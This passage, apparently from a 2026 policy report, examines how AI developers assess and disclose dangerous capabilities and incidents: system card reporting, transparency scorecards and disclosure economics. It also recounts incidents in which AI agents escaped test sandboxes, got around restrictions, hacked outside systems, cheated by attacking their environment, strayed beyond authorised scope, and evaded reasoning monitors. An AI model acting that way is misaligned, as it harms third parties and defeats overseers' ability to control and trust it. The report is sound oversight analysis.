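- it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

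On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the finding to internal tests over the previous few days and to expert assessments, but gives no scores, so readers could not check it for themselves. Despite the uncertainty, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, monitored the model for risky actions and tested its safeguards harder.

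By 1 September OpenAI had published much more. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, a widely used engine for running web code. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

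These results are specific and alarming, but they don't quite meet the first condition. They cover one browser engine, one browser and one operating system, while the condition refers to "many" systems. It also requires the model to work without human intervention, whereas OpenAI says Astra works "without a person guiding each step" when it has the right tools and access. An expert could help a good deal without guiding each step. OpenAI resolved the doubt by giving Astra the more dangerous rating, which brought stricter safeguards. But a reputation for extraordinary hacking ability may also appeal to customers who want to defend their systems.

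OpenAI's judgement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm mattered more for the public. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real figure could be far lower, because OpenAI also uses filters outside the model and watches for suspicious accounts. The refusal rate shows a large improvement, but it doesn't show whether the remaining risk is small enough, and OpenAI's framework doesn't give a number for how small it must be.

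OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in. It gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated setting and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A model that cheats 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 such tests without cheating (0.97¹⁰⁰), so readers need to know the number and variety of tests to interpret a score of zero. When OpenAI revised the system card on 9 September, six days after release, it added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

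Some of the published evidence counted against release. OpenAI's monitors check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI disclosed that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage without setting them off. OpenAI gave more weight to Astra's better behaviour in ordinary tests and to the fact that most of the evasion occurred when Astra was told to evade. That judgement may be sound, but a more cautious company could have kept Astra in-house on the same findings until its monitors improved.

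OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but initially gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned users that its safeguards might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Decisions that self-assessment changed

The August finding on Astra interrupted work inside OpenAI, and the September rating limited what most customers could do with the model, so these assessments were not purely ceremonial. Other delays are weaker evidence that assessments change what the company does. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back a large training run until 28 August. But damage to another company prompted the pause, and almost any firm would react to such an event.

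The most important case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a new flagship model that OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release after internal safety tests. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, meaning the limits that users or the company had set for its work. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for improving on this same behaviour. The shelved release is strong evidence that self-assessment can change a developer's decisions.

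The decision still doesn't show whether OpenAI was following its framework or would have acted anyway. The company had its own reasons to act, as chemical companies do to prevent accidents. Its agents had recently broken out of their test environments, politicians and journalists were watching it closely, and another incident with GPT-6.1 Astra would have been very damaging. OpenAI could also keep selling the original Astra, so it stood to lose less revenue by waiting than a company with nothing else to sell.

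Anthropic's record is less clear-cut. Its CB-1 finding led to extra safeguards, and the company reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to an older model. But according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was not slowing development broadly when it raised its misalignment rating in August. It did say it had no plans to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. But companies also keep models internal because the models cost too much to run or a better one is nearly ready, so that choice alone is weak evidence of restraint.

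The August report made one sceptic more favourable to Anthropic's approach. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi admitted having been wrong to doubt the value of periodic reports, because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts it did not have to disclose. Those disclosures are evidence of candour, while the GPT-6.1 decision is evidence that an assessment can stop a release.

Outsiders also see a skewed sample of decisions, because a company has good reason to disclose that it held a model back but little reason to disclose that a reviewer wanted a delay and was overruled. OpenAI released one Astra model whose monitoring had become less reliable and shelved another that strayed from its instructions. Its standard of sufficiently minimising risk would have allowed the opposite choice in either case. If OpenAI published a pass mark for staying within scope before testing its next model, outsiders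 could check whether the result determined the release decision.

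## What system cards and public reports include and omit

Most of what outsiders learn about a model's dangerous abilities comes from a few lines in a system card, often a percentage and a sentence or two of interpretation. If OpenAI published the pass mark for a test, it would be useful only to readers who also knew how OpenAI had run the test.

### Six facts behind a percentage

If a system card reports only that a model scored 70% on a test of solving laboratory problems in virology, a reader can't tell whether that score is alarming.

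| What the reader needs | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version | The company may have tested an early version, or one that refuses dangerous requests and so scores low |
| Task set | Getting 70% on textbook facts is less worrying than getting 70% on problems that only experienced laboratory staff can solve |
| Elicitation (how hard the testers tried to get the model to do well) | Better prompts, more tools or more attempts might have raised the score to 85% |
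| Human baseline | The result is alarming if experts score 40%, and much less so if they score 95% |
| Uncertainty | With few questions, luck can move the score a long way |
| Rule linking the result to the conclusion | Without one, the company could have called 50%, 70% or 90% acceptable |

Luck can affect a test score more than readers might expect. A model that answers 23 of 33 questions correctly scores 70%. If those questions are like a random sample of the ones the company could have asked, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be from 54% to 85%. With 330 questions and the same score, the margin would be about 5 points.

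*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard with 28 criteria for reporting on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score) for chemical and biological dangers. It draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, universities, non-profits and AI companies. Medicine has long had similar standards for reporting clinical trials.

Some of STREAM's criteria are simple, such as giving the number of questions. The hardest are about interpretation. STREAM asks the company to describe the evidence that would have changed its conclusion, and to say whether it wrote this down before the test. It also asks how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they had any notable disagreements about them. A company that answered all of these would reveal much of the internal review that outsiders currently can't see.

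McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers share details that would help an attacker only with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print its statement in the card. They also stress that STREAM rates the reporting, not the test, so a clear description of a pointless test could get full marks.

### Three reports against the checklist

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so, like SaferAI, they were using their own standard. For most tests, two of them scored the reporting separately before the group settled disagreements, and they invited the companies to object.

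Some STREAM criteria are alternatives to each other, so 23 applied. Sixteen of these were at least partly met by at least one report, including eight that were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven. The documentation for individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19.

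An example from each report shows how a missing detail can change what a result means.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model solves laboratory problems. OpenAI used a format in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must pick every right answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report was not deceptive, since it disclosed the format and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the report came out. But a reader without specialist knowledge would have concluded from the report that o3 was no better than o1.

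Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. This comparison is also imperfect, because the experts took a harder version of one test than the model did. Even so, readers who learn that a model performs about as well as experts would judge its danger very differently from readers who learn only that it beats earlier models.

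Anthropic used a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons and gave no examples, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan the steps of a project.

None of the three companies gave an example question, fully described how it drew out the model's abilities, or stated concrete conditions under which it would have reached a different conclusion. Some of these omissions are defensible, because example questions can reveal dangerous knowledge or leak into later models' training data, and the methods for drawing out abilities may have commercial value. Reed and colleagues respond that a company can publish one question with the sensitive parts removed and show the full methods to an outsider.

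Companies have less excuse for not stating which results would have changed their conclusions, since they already had some of this information. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance but didn't publish them. Anthropic publishes a threshold for many individual tests but doesn't explain how the results combine, so a reader can't tell what the company would conclude if a model passed three thresholds and missed four.

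These scores are from early 2025, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. They picked three of the most detailed reports available, so the typical report at the time was probably worse. Some later disclosures do better on particular points, such as OpenAI's warning that GPT-6 Astra might have seen the answers to a hacking test.

### Who ran the test, and on what terms

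A system card can describe a test in full without saying who ran it, what they had access to or who paid them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a template for reporting this context and checked 20 existing reports against it. Developers and outside evaluators had published these reports between October 2023 and February 2025. For each item in the template, a report scored 0 if it omitted the item, 1 if it covered it minimally and 2 if it covered it fully.

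| Item | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What it covered | 1.25 |
| How it worked | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choices made | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Integrity (how evaluators were chosen and paid) | 0.15 |

The overall average was 0.86. The reports did best on technical description and worst on the facts a reader would use to judge the evaluators' independence. Only three of the 20 gave any information about evaluators' selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and even those mostly described the people who supplied a human baseline rather than the team that ran the evaluation. Seven reported what access or resources the evaluators had.

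Outside evaluators disclosed only slightly more than developers. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes averaged roughly 1.0, and the 13 by developers averaged 0.8. Scores also varied within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. Secrecy rules alone are unlikely to explain the gaps, since the same company had sometimes published far more.

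None of the reports explained what would make its results out of date, such as further training or new tools. Companies keep changing models after release, and without this information readers cannot tell when a result stops applying.

Staufer and colleagues scored reports only on thoroughness, so a report that frankly admitted it had not been reviewed could get full marks for review. Three-point scores are coarse, but a score of 0.15 out of 2 for conflicts of interest is low enough to show that these reports rarely covered them.

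### Late, missing and thin cards

Even a thorough system card can't help people decide whether to use a model if it is published long after the model's release. In 2025, three leading developers published cards late or not at all.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in March 2025, labelled "experimental", and published a short card about three weeks later. The version of the card that Reed and colleagues assessed is dated 27 June, three months after the model became available. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later. That December, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), a scorecard from a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, advised xAI to allow more testing before release than it had for Grok 4.

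OpenAI had some basis for saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, because it was less capable than o3, which came out with a system card two days later. But companies apply labels like "experimental" and "not a frontier model" to their own products, so if the label determines whether a card is required, a company can decide whether it has to publish one.

Late system cards from the leading American developers seem to be a smaller problem in 2026, and the widest gaps in disclosure are now elsewhere. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 is dated the day of the model's release, and OpenAI revised its card for GPT-6 Astra six days after that model's release.

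SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026). Only nine of those 31 had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis excluded general assurances about safe training. It also excluded results for related models, so a test of a company's main model didn't count for the smaller versions. The 3.6% figure would look better if the firm had counted families of models instead. The firm warned that a missing result doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. DeepSeek, for instance, says it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks.

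Public reporting on image and video generators also has gaps. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, reviews public documents for 14 widely used generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no card. Among the generators with cards, only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and abuse material. The others may have undisclosed safeguards, but parents and regulators can't tell from the documents.

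### Longer cards

Model cards were originally meant to be a page or two long. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was six pages. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was about 120 pages, nearly three times as long as its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier.

Six pages are too few to describe a serious set of tests, but a long card doesn't necessarily document its tests well. No test in Anthropic's 120-page card met more than 11 of the 23 STREAM criteria. The best-documented test in OpenAI's much shorter o3 card did slightly better, meeting 11 of 20.

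System cards get longer when companies run more tests and print more charts, whether or not those tests bear on the decision to release. The information readers most often lack would add little length, since an example test question takes a paragraph and the score that would have stopped the release takes a line. Extra pages can also hide unwelcome results. Few customers will find a result on page 97, but the company can still claim to have disclosed everything.

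Long cards are also hard to compare. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) turned several new models into Pokémon-style trading cards to make the differences easier to see. They complain that developers often run different tests, and that even results on the same benchmark may come from different versions, tools or settings. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is trying to organise this material on a larger scale, and by 4 June 2026 it had collected 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models. Such a collection makes missing information easier to spot, but it can't fill in what developers never published.

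### Three scorecards

Since few people will read hundreds of pages for each company, several groups of researchers read the documents for them and publish scores.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, from the size of the training data and the water used in training to risk thresholds and whistleblower protection. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six of the 13. The average score was about 40 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

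Companies usually published some results on risks but said little about their methods. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, a reader can't tell a capable model from one that has memorised the answers.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe the fall as a reversal of earlier progress, but they had also rewritten the indicators and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI and DeepSeek. Scores also fell for companies assessed in both years, by 29 points for Meta, 14 for OpenAI and 5 for Anthropic, though the new indicators could account for part of that. The clearest evidence of a real decline is that AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

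In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, which the companies had accepted between July 2023 and July 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

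Scores on individual promises varied widely around that average. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because many of them don't make models that produce either and so got the points automatically. They averaged 17% on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The paper also gives this figure as 22.9%, but it can't be above 21%, because eleven companies scored zero and no other got more than two of the three points.

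A zero in this study means that the researchers found too little public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without publishing evidence and still scored badly. Publishing too much about security could also help thieves. The commitments were also vague. Meta, for example, got its point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of judgements, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording.

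The third scorecard is the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Institute staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the area scores.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
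|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not rated | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | 0.33 |

No developer has scored above a C+ overall in these three editions. In the latest edition, the best grade for existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, was a D+.

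Small changes in this table mean very little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in 2026 because its score fell by 0.03. Between the last two editions, two experts left the panel and one joined, and the institute added indicators on major safety incidents and military use. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in one edition and fell by more than half in the next. The company may have changed that much in a year, but a change in the evidence or the panel's standards seems at least as likely.

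### Rewarding disclosure instead of safety

One objection to all three scorecards is that they measure how much companies publish, and a company can publish a lot while building dangerous models. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves.

The transparency index is designed to measure transparency. Customers can learn a lot from IBM's score of 95 about how IBM documents its models, but very little about whether a more powerful model from another company could help someone make a weapon. The institute behind the AI Safety Index acknowledges that it can't independently verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

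Some of the Index's indicators reward cooperation with the raters. One records whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another records whether it endorsed a 2025 statement that the institute had organised, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A careful company could reasonably decline to do either.

The Index includes some evidence that companies don't control. Its area on current harms draws on outside safety benchmarks, incidents and military use. Meta got a D- there in 2026, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-. Meta still ranked well above both overall because it did better on risk assessment, its safety framework, governance and information sharing, four areas that depend heavily on documents. The area on current harms, however, provides little evidence about the catastrophic risks that frameworks are supposed to address.

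The raters' best defence for marking undisclosed practices as absent is that it gives companies a reason to disclose them. If raters gave companies the benefit of the doubt, a developer that published nothing would score as well as one that published a clean record, and better than one that admitted a problem. But this method works only if readers understand what the score measures. A low score is a good reason to ask a company for evidence, and even a high score shows only that the company has supplied documents, which somebody still has to check.

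Another weakness, which the defence doesn't answer, is that an indicator that gives a point for publishing risk results gives it whether the results are good or bad. That is fair to candid companies, but it means a model could become more dangerous from year to year without its developer losing a point, as long as the developer kept publishing.

### A questionnaire that companies answer about themselves

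The G7, a group of large democracies, has a reporting system without scores. In 2023 it agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. The code's 11 commitments cover matters such as risk management and transparency. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a voluntary questionnaire on how organisations follow the code. Companies describe in their own words how they identify risks, secure their models, handle incidents and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers.

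Every company gets the same questions, so readers can compare companies more easily than with system cards. The answers also put a company's claims on record, where a journalist or a former employee can contradict them. In September 2025 the OECD published a comparison of the first submissions, about 20 in all.

The questionnaire is a weaker check on conduct than the scorecards. A company can answer a question about how it identifies risks by accurately describing its procedures, without mentioning that a particular model did badly. The questionnaire has no pass mark and doesn't call for the kind of detail about a single test that STREAM does. It resembles the chemical companies' yearly self-assessments, with one important improvement, which is that the public can read the answers. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for taking part, so a company's description of itself can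 raise its score on an independent index.

### Whether ratings change conduct

Environmental ratings provide the best evidence that a bad score can change what a company does. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred American firms after a rating agency widened its coverage to include many of them. Firms that got poor environmental ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than firms with better ratings or none. The effect was concentrated in heavily regulated industries and among firms that still had low-cost ways to improve.

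The AI Safety Index doesn't show the same pattern so far. Of the seven companies in all three editions, the three that started highest gained an average of 0.15 points by summer 2026, while the four that started lowest gained 0.01. Among those four, Meta and Z.ai each rose by 0.26, DeepSeek rose by 0.10, and xAI fell by 0.58. The sample is too small and the scores too unstable to refute the idea that poor ratings lead to improvement, but the results don't support it either.

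There is better evidence that ratings change what companies publish. For the 2024 transparency index, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training. Three developers earned about half of their points from the new information. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to complete the institute's survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had earlier used the survey to share details of their whistleblower policies.

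This fits Chatterji and Toffel's finding about cheap improvements, because answering a survey costs a company much less than delaying a model. But disclosure doesn't last the way a factory's new filter does, because an AI company has to disclose everything again for each new model. The average score on the transparency index fell by 18 points a year after its large rise, though the new indicators make it hard to say how much of the drop came from companies disclosing less.

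Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 transparency index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a very high one. If so, scorecards will have the most influence on companies that worry about embarrassment. xAI, whose score on the AI Safety Index has fallen in both editions since summer 2025, didn't return the latest survey.

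## How companies disclose incidents and mistakes

Scorecards such as the AI Safety Index assume that a company lacks any practice it hasn't disclosed. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if buyers treat sellers this way, every seller can end up disclosing what it knows, even without a law requiring it. Companies do keep quiet about some mistakes, so at least one of the assumptions behind the result must fail in practice.

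### Why silence should give a company away

Suppose a bank would pay $100 million for a contract with an AI developer whose models caused no serious incidents last year, and $10 million less for each incident. Firm A had no incidents, Firm B had three and Firm C had nine, so their contracts are worth $100 million, $70 million and $10 million. The bank knows the three records, but not which firm has which.

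If all three firms stay silent, the bank offers each the average, $60 million. Firm A can get $100 million by publishing its record, so it publishes. The bank now knows that a silent firm must be B or C, and lowers its offer to the average of those two, $40 million. Firm B therefore publishes too, to get $70 million. The bank then offers Firm C $10 million whether it publishes or not. Economists call this chain of disclosures unravelling.

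The argument assumes that the bank knows the firms have counted their incidents, that it can check what they publish, and that publishing costs nothing.

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, dropped the first of these assumptions in 1985. Suppose there are six firms, two with each record, and in each pair one firm has searched its logs and the other hasn't. The A and B firms that searched publish their records. The other four firms stay silent. Three of them never searched, and their contracts are worth $100 million, $70 million and $10 million. The fourth is the C firm that searched and found nine incidents, and its contract is also worth $10 million. The bank can't tell the four apart, so it offers each one the average, $47.5 million. The C firm that is hiding its incidents therefore gets nearly five times what its contract is worth.

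A firm in this example still gains by searching its logs, because it can publish a good record and hide a bad one. But if it had to publish whatever it found, or if a court could order it to hand over the results, it might prefer not to search them.

Unravelling also fails if the bank can't check the records. Firm C can then falsely claim to have had no incidents, so the bank can't rely on Firm A's true claim. An admission of failure is easier to believe, since a company rarely has a reason to invent one.

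Legal costs can also stop the chain. In the three-firm example, if publishing its three incidents cost Firm B $35 million in lawsuits, it would be left with $35 million, less than the $40 million it can get by staying silent alongside Firm C. Firm B would then stay silent, and Firm C would get $30 million more than its contract is worth.

### Five disclosures in 2026

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had got into outside systems without permission. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The delay runs from the first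 day of the event to the day the public learned which company's model was involved, and is shown as a range where the source gives only a month.

| Incident | Date of event | Who found it | Date of disclosure | What prompted disclosure | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents | 21 July | Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July | 10 |
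| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister | OpenAI had emailed the agency on 10 September | 97 |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | 30 July | OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records | 91–120, from the earliest event |
| Meta: one company | No date in AP's timeline | Not stated by AP | 5 August | Anthropic had disclosed the same problem with the test environment a week earlier | Unknown |
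| Google: three companies | May | Not stated by AP | 18 September | An inquiry from the Wall Street Journal | 110–140 |

The delay before disclosure includes both the time before a company knew about an incident and the time it knew but said nothing. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident one day after it made the connection, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents six days after identifying them. OpenAI had known about the Medicare portal incident for at least 43 days when the public found out.

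Anthropic comes closest to prompt self-disclosure. On 23 July it began searching its records of 141,006 test runs and stopped its hacking tests. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published three days later. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything, so Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents quiet. But the evidence had been in its records since April, and it looked only because OpenAI had announced a break-in. Until late July, Anthropic was in the same position as those of Dye's firms that have never searched their logs.

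According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible, before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day and told the public the next. The disclosure was quick, but it is weak evidence of candour because silence would have been risky: the name of an OpenAI system had already turned up in Hugging Face's own investigation.

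Accounts of who discovered the problem also differ. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had found the activity internally. According to the technical report, published five weeks later, the alert on 19 July was about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and staff had no sign at the time that it was related to Hugging Face. The two companies discovered the connection when they compared what they had found. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face informed it.

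OpenAI found the Medicare incident through its own review of billions of agent runs, before any outsider had mentioned it. It then took at least 29 days to tell the agency concerned. It emailed an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company's explanation that it was "validating and investigating the facts".

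OpenAI was only partly responsible for the two weeks of silence that followed. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, and ministerial staff worried that the company might announce the breach before the government was ready. The simple theory leaves out that a victim may have its own reasons to want silence.

That same month OpenAI promised to publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If those periods start when OpenAI records an incident internally, the longer limit would have required it to publish the Medicare case by 28 August.

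The incidents at Meta and Google show that unravelling can work and can fail. Irregular, a security start-up, ran the tests in which Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models reached outside systems. After Anthropic described the problem, outsiders had good reason to suspect that Irregular's other customers had it too, and those customers could no longer easily claim that they had no reason to look. Meta disclosed its incident within a week.

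Google confirmed its incidents 44 days after Meta, and only when a newspaper asked. It may have known about them for months, or it may have looked for them late. Google said nothing over the summer, and outsiders can't tell from silence whether a company is hiding incidents or hasn't looked for them.

OpenAI's disclosure had legal consequences almost immediately. On 3 August, 13 days after the announcement, 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company, telling it to preserve 11 categories of records (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Three of the categories are defined partly in words from OpenAI's own public statement, so a lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI should have published less. But the letter also relies on press reports and on Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, so the attorneys general would have had considerable information even if OpenAI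 had said nothing.

### Why the table can't give a rate of candour

The table contains only incidents that became public, so it can't be used to work out what share of their incidents the four companies disclosed. The five it lists, which the companies often disclosed slowly, could be all that occurred or 1% of five hundred.

In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers didn't necessarily mean they had had no incidents. Google's incidents had already happened in May, and Google might still be missing from the table if the Wall Street Journal hadn't asked about them.

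Many incidents appear to be missing from public disclosures. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in late September that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Many may be trivial, because companies and researchers can use "incident" for anything from a blocked connection to a break-in.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI provides the closest thing to a disclosure rate. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, OpenAI had made public at most about a third of the incidents. No court has tested the claim, and not all 80 were successful attacks. In a statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI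 calls its effort to understand and address such behaviour "extensive and transparent" and objects to being singled out for a problem that it says every major lab has found.

### Admissions that nobody forced

A disclosure is better evidence of candour when outsiders had no other way of learning the facts. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which AI agents misbehaved, and 24 of them come from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, including 13 from the Mythos Preview card, and three come from an OpenAI blog post.

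The number of cases depends on how companies write as well as on how their models behave, because METR included only incidents that the documents described individually and in enough detail. Counting cases would make Anthropic's models look the worst, much as the oil terminal at Dalmeny would have seemed to become more dangerous once its staff started reporting near misses. Two further incidents came from companies that shared them with METR anonymously, so these companies were evidently willing to tell an evaluator things they wouldn't publish under their own names.

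Companies sometimes disclose small but embarrassing incidents. Anthropic disclosed in October that 83 days earlier, on 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police site had marked the message as spam and nobody had forwarded it, so the incident would probably never have become public if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

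Other disclosures bear more directly on whether a model is safe. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised in four test runs that its target was a real company, but had not stopped for that reason in any of them. On 23 October, it added that Mythos 5 had been "very difficult to shift" from an attack during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, even after Anthropic told the model that it was dealing with real people. The second disclosure was less voluntary than the first, since the institute was running the test. On 5 August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) had already reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 during security evaluations, which may have been the same episode.

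OpenAI's technical report on Hugging Face contains admissions of a different kind. The public already knew about the break-in, but not about the mistakes inside OpenAI that came before it. The report gives these dates:

- On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent a task that it could not complete, and the agent tried to get around its restrictions.
- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission.
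- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test, but the people on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut that system down and made some fixes, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

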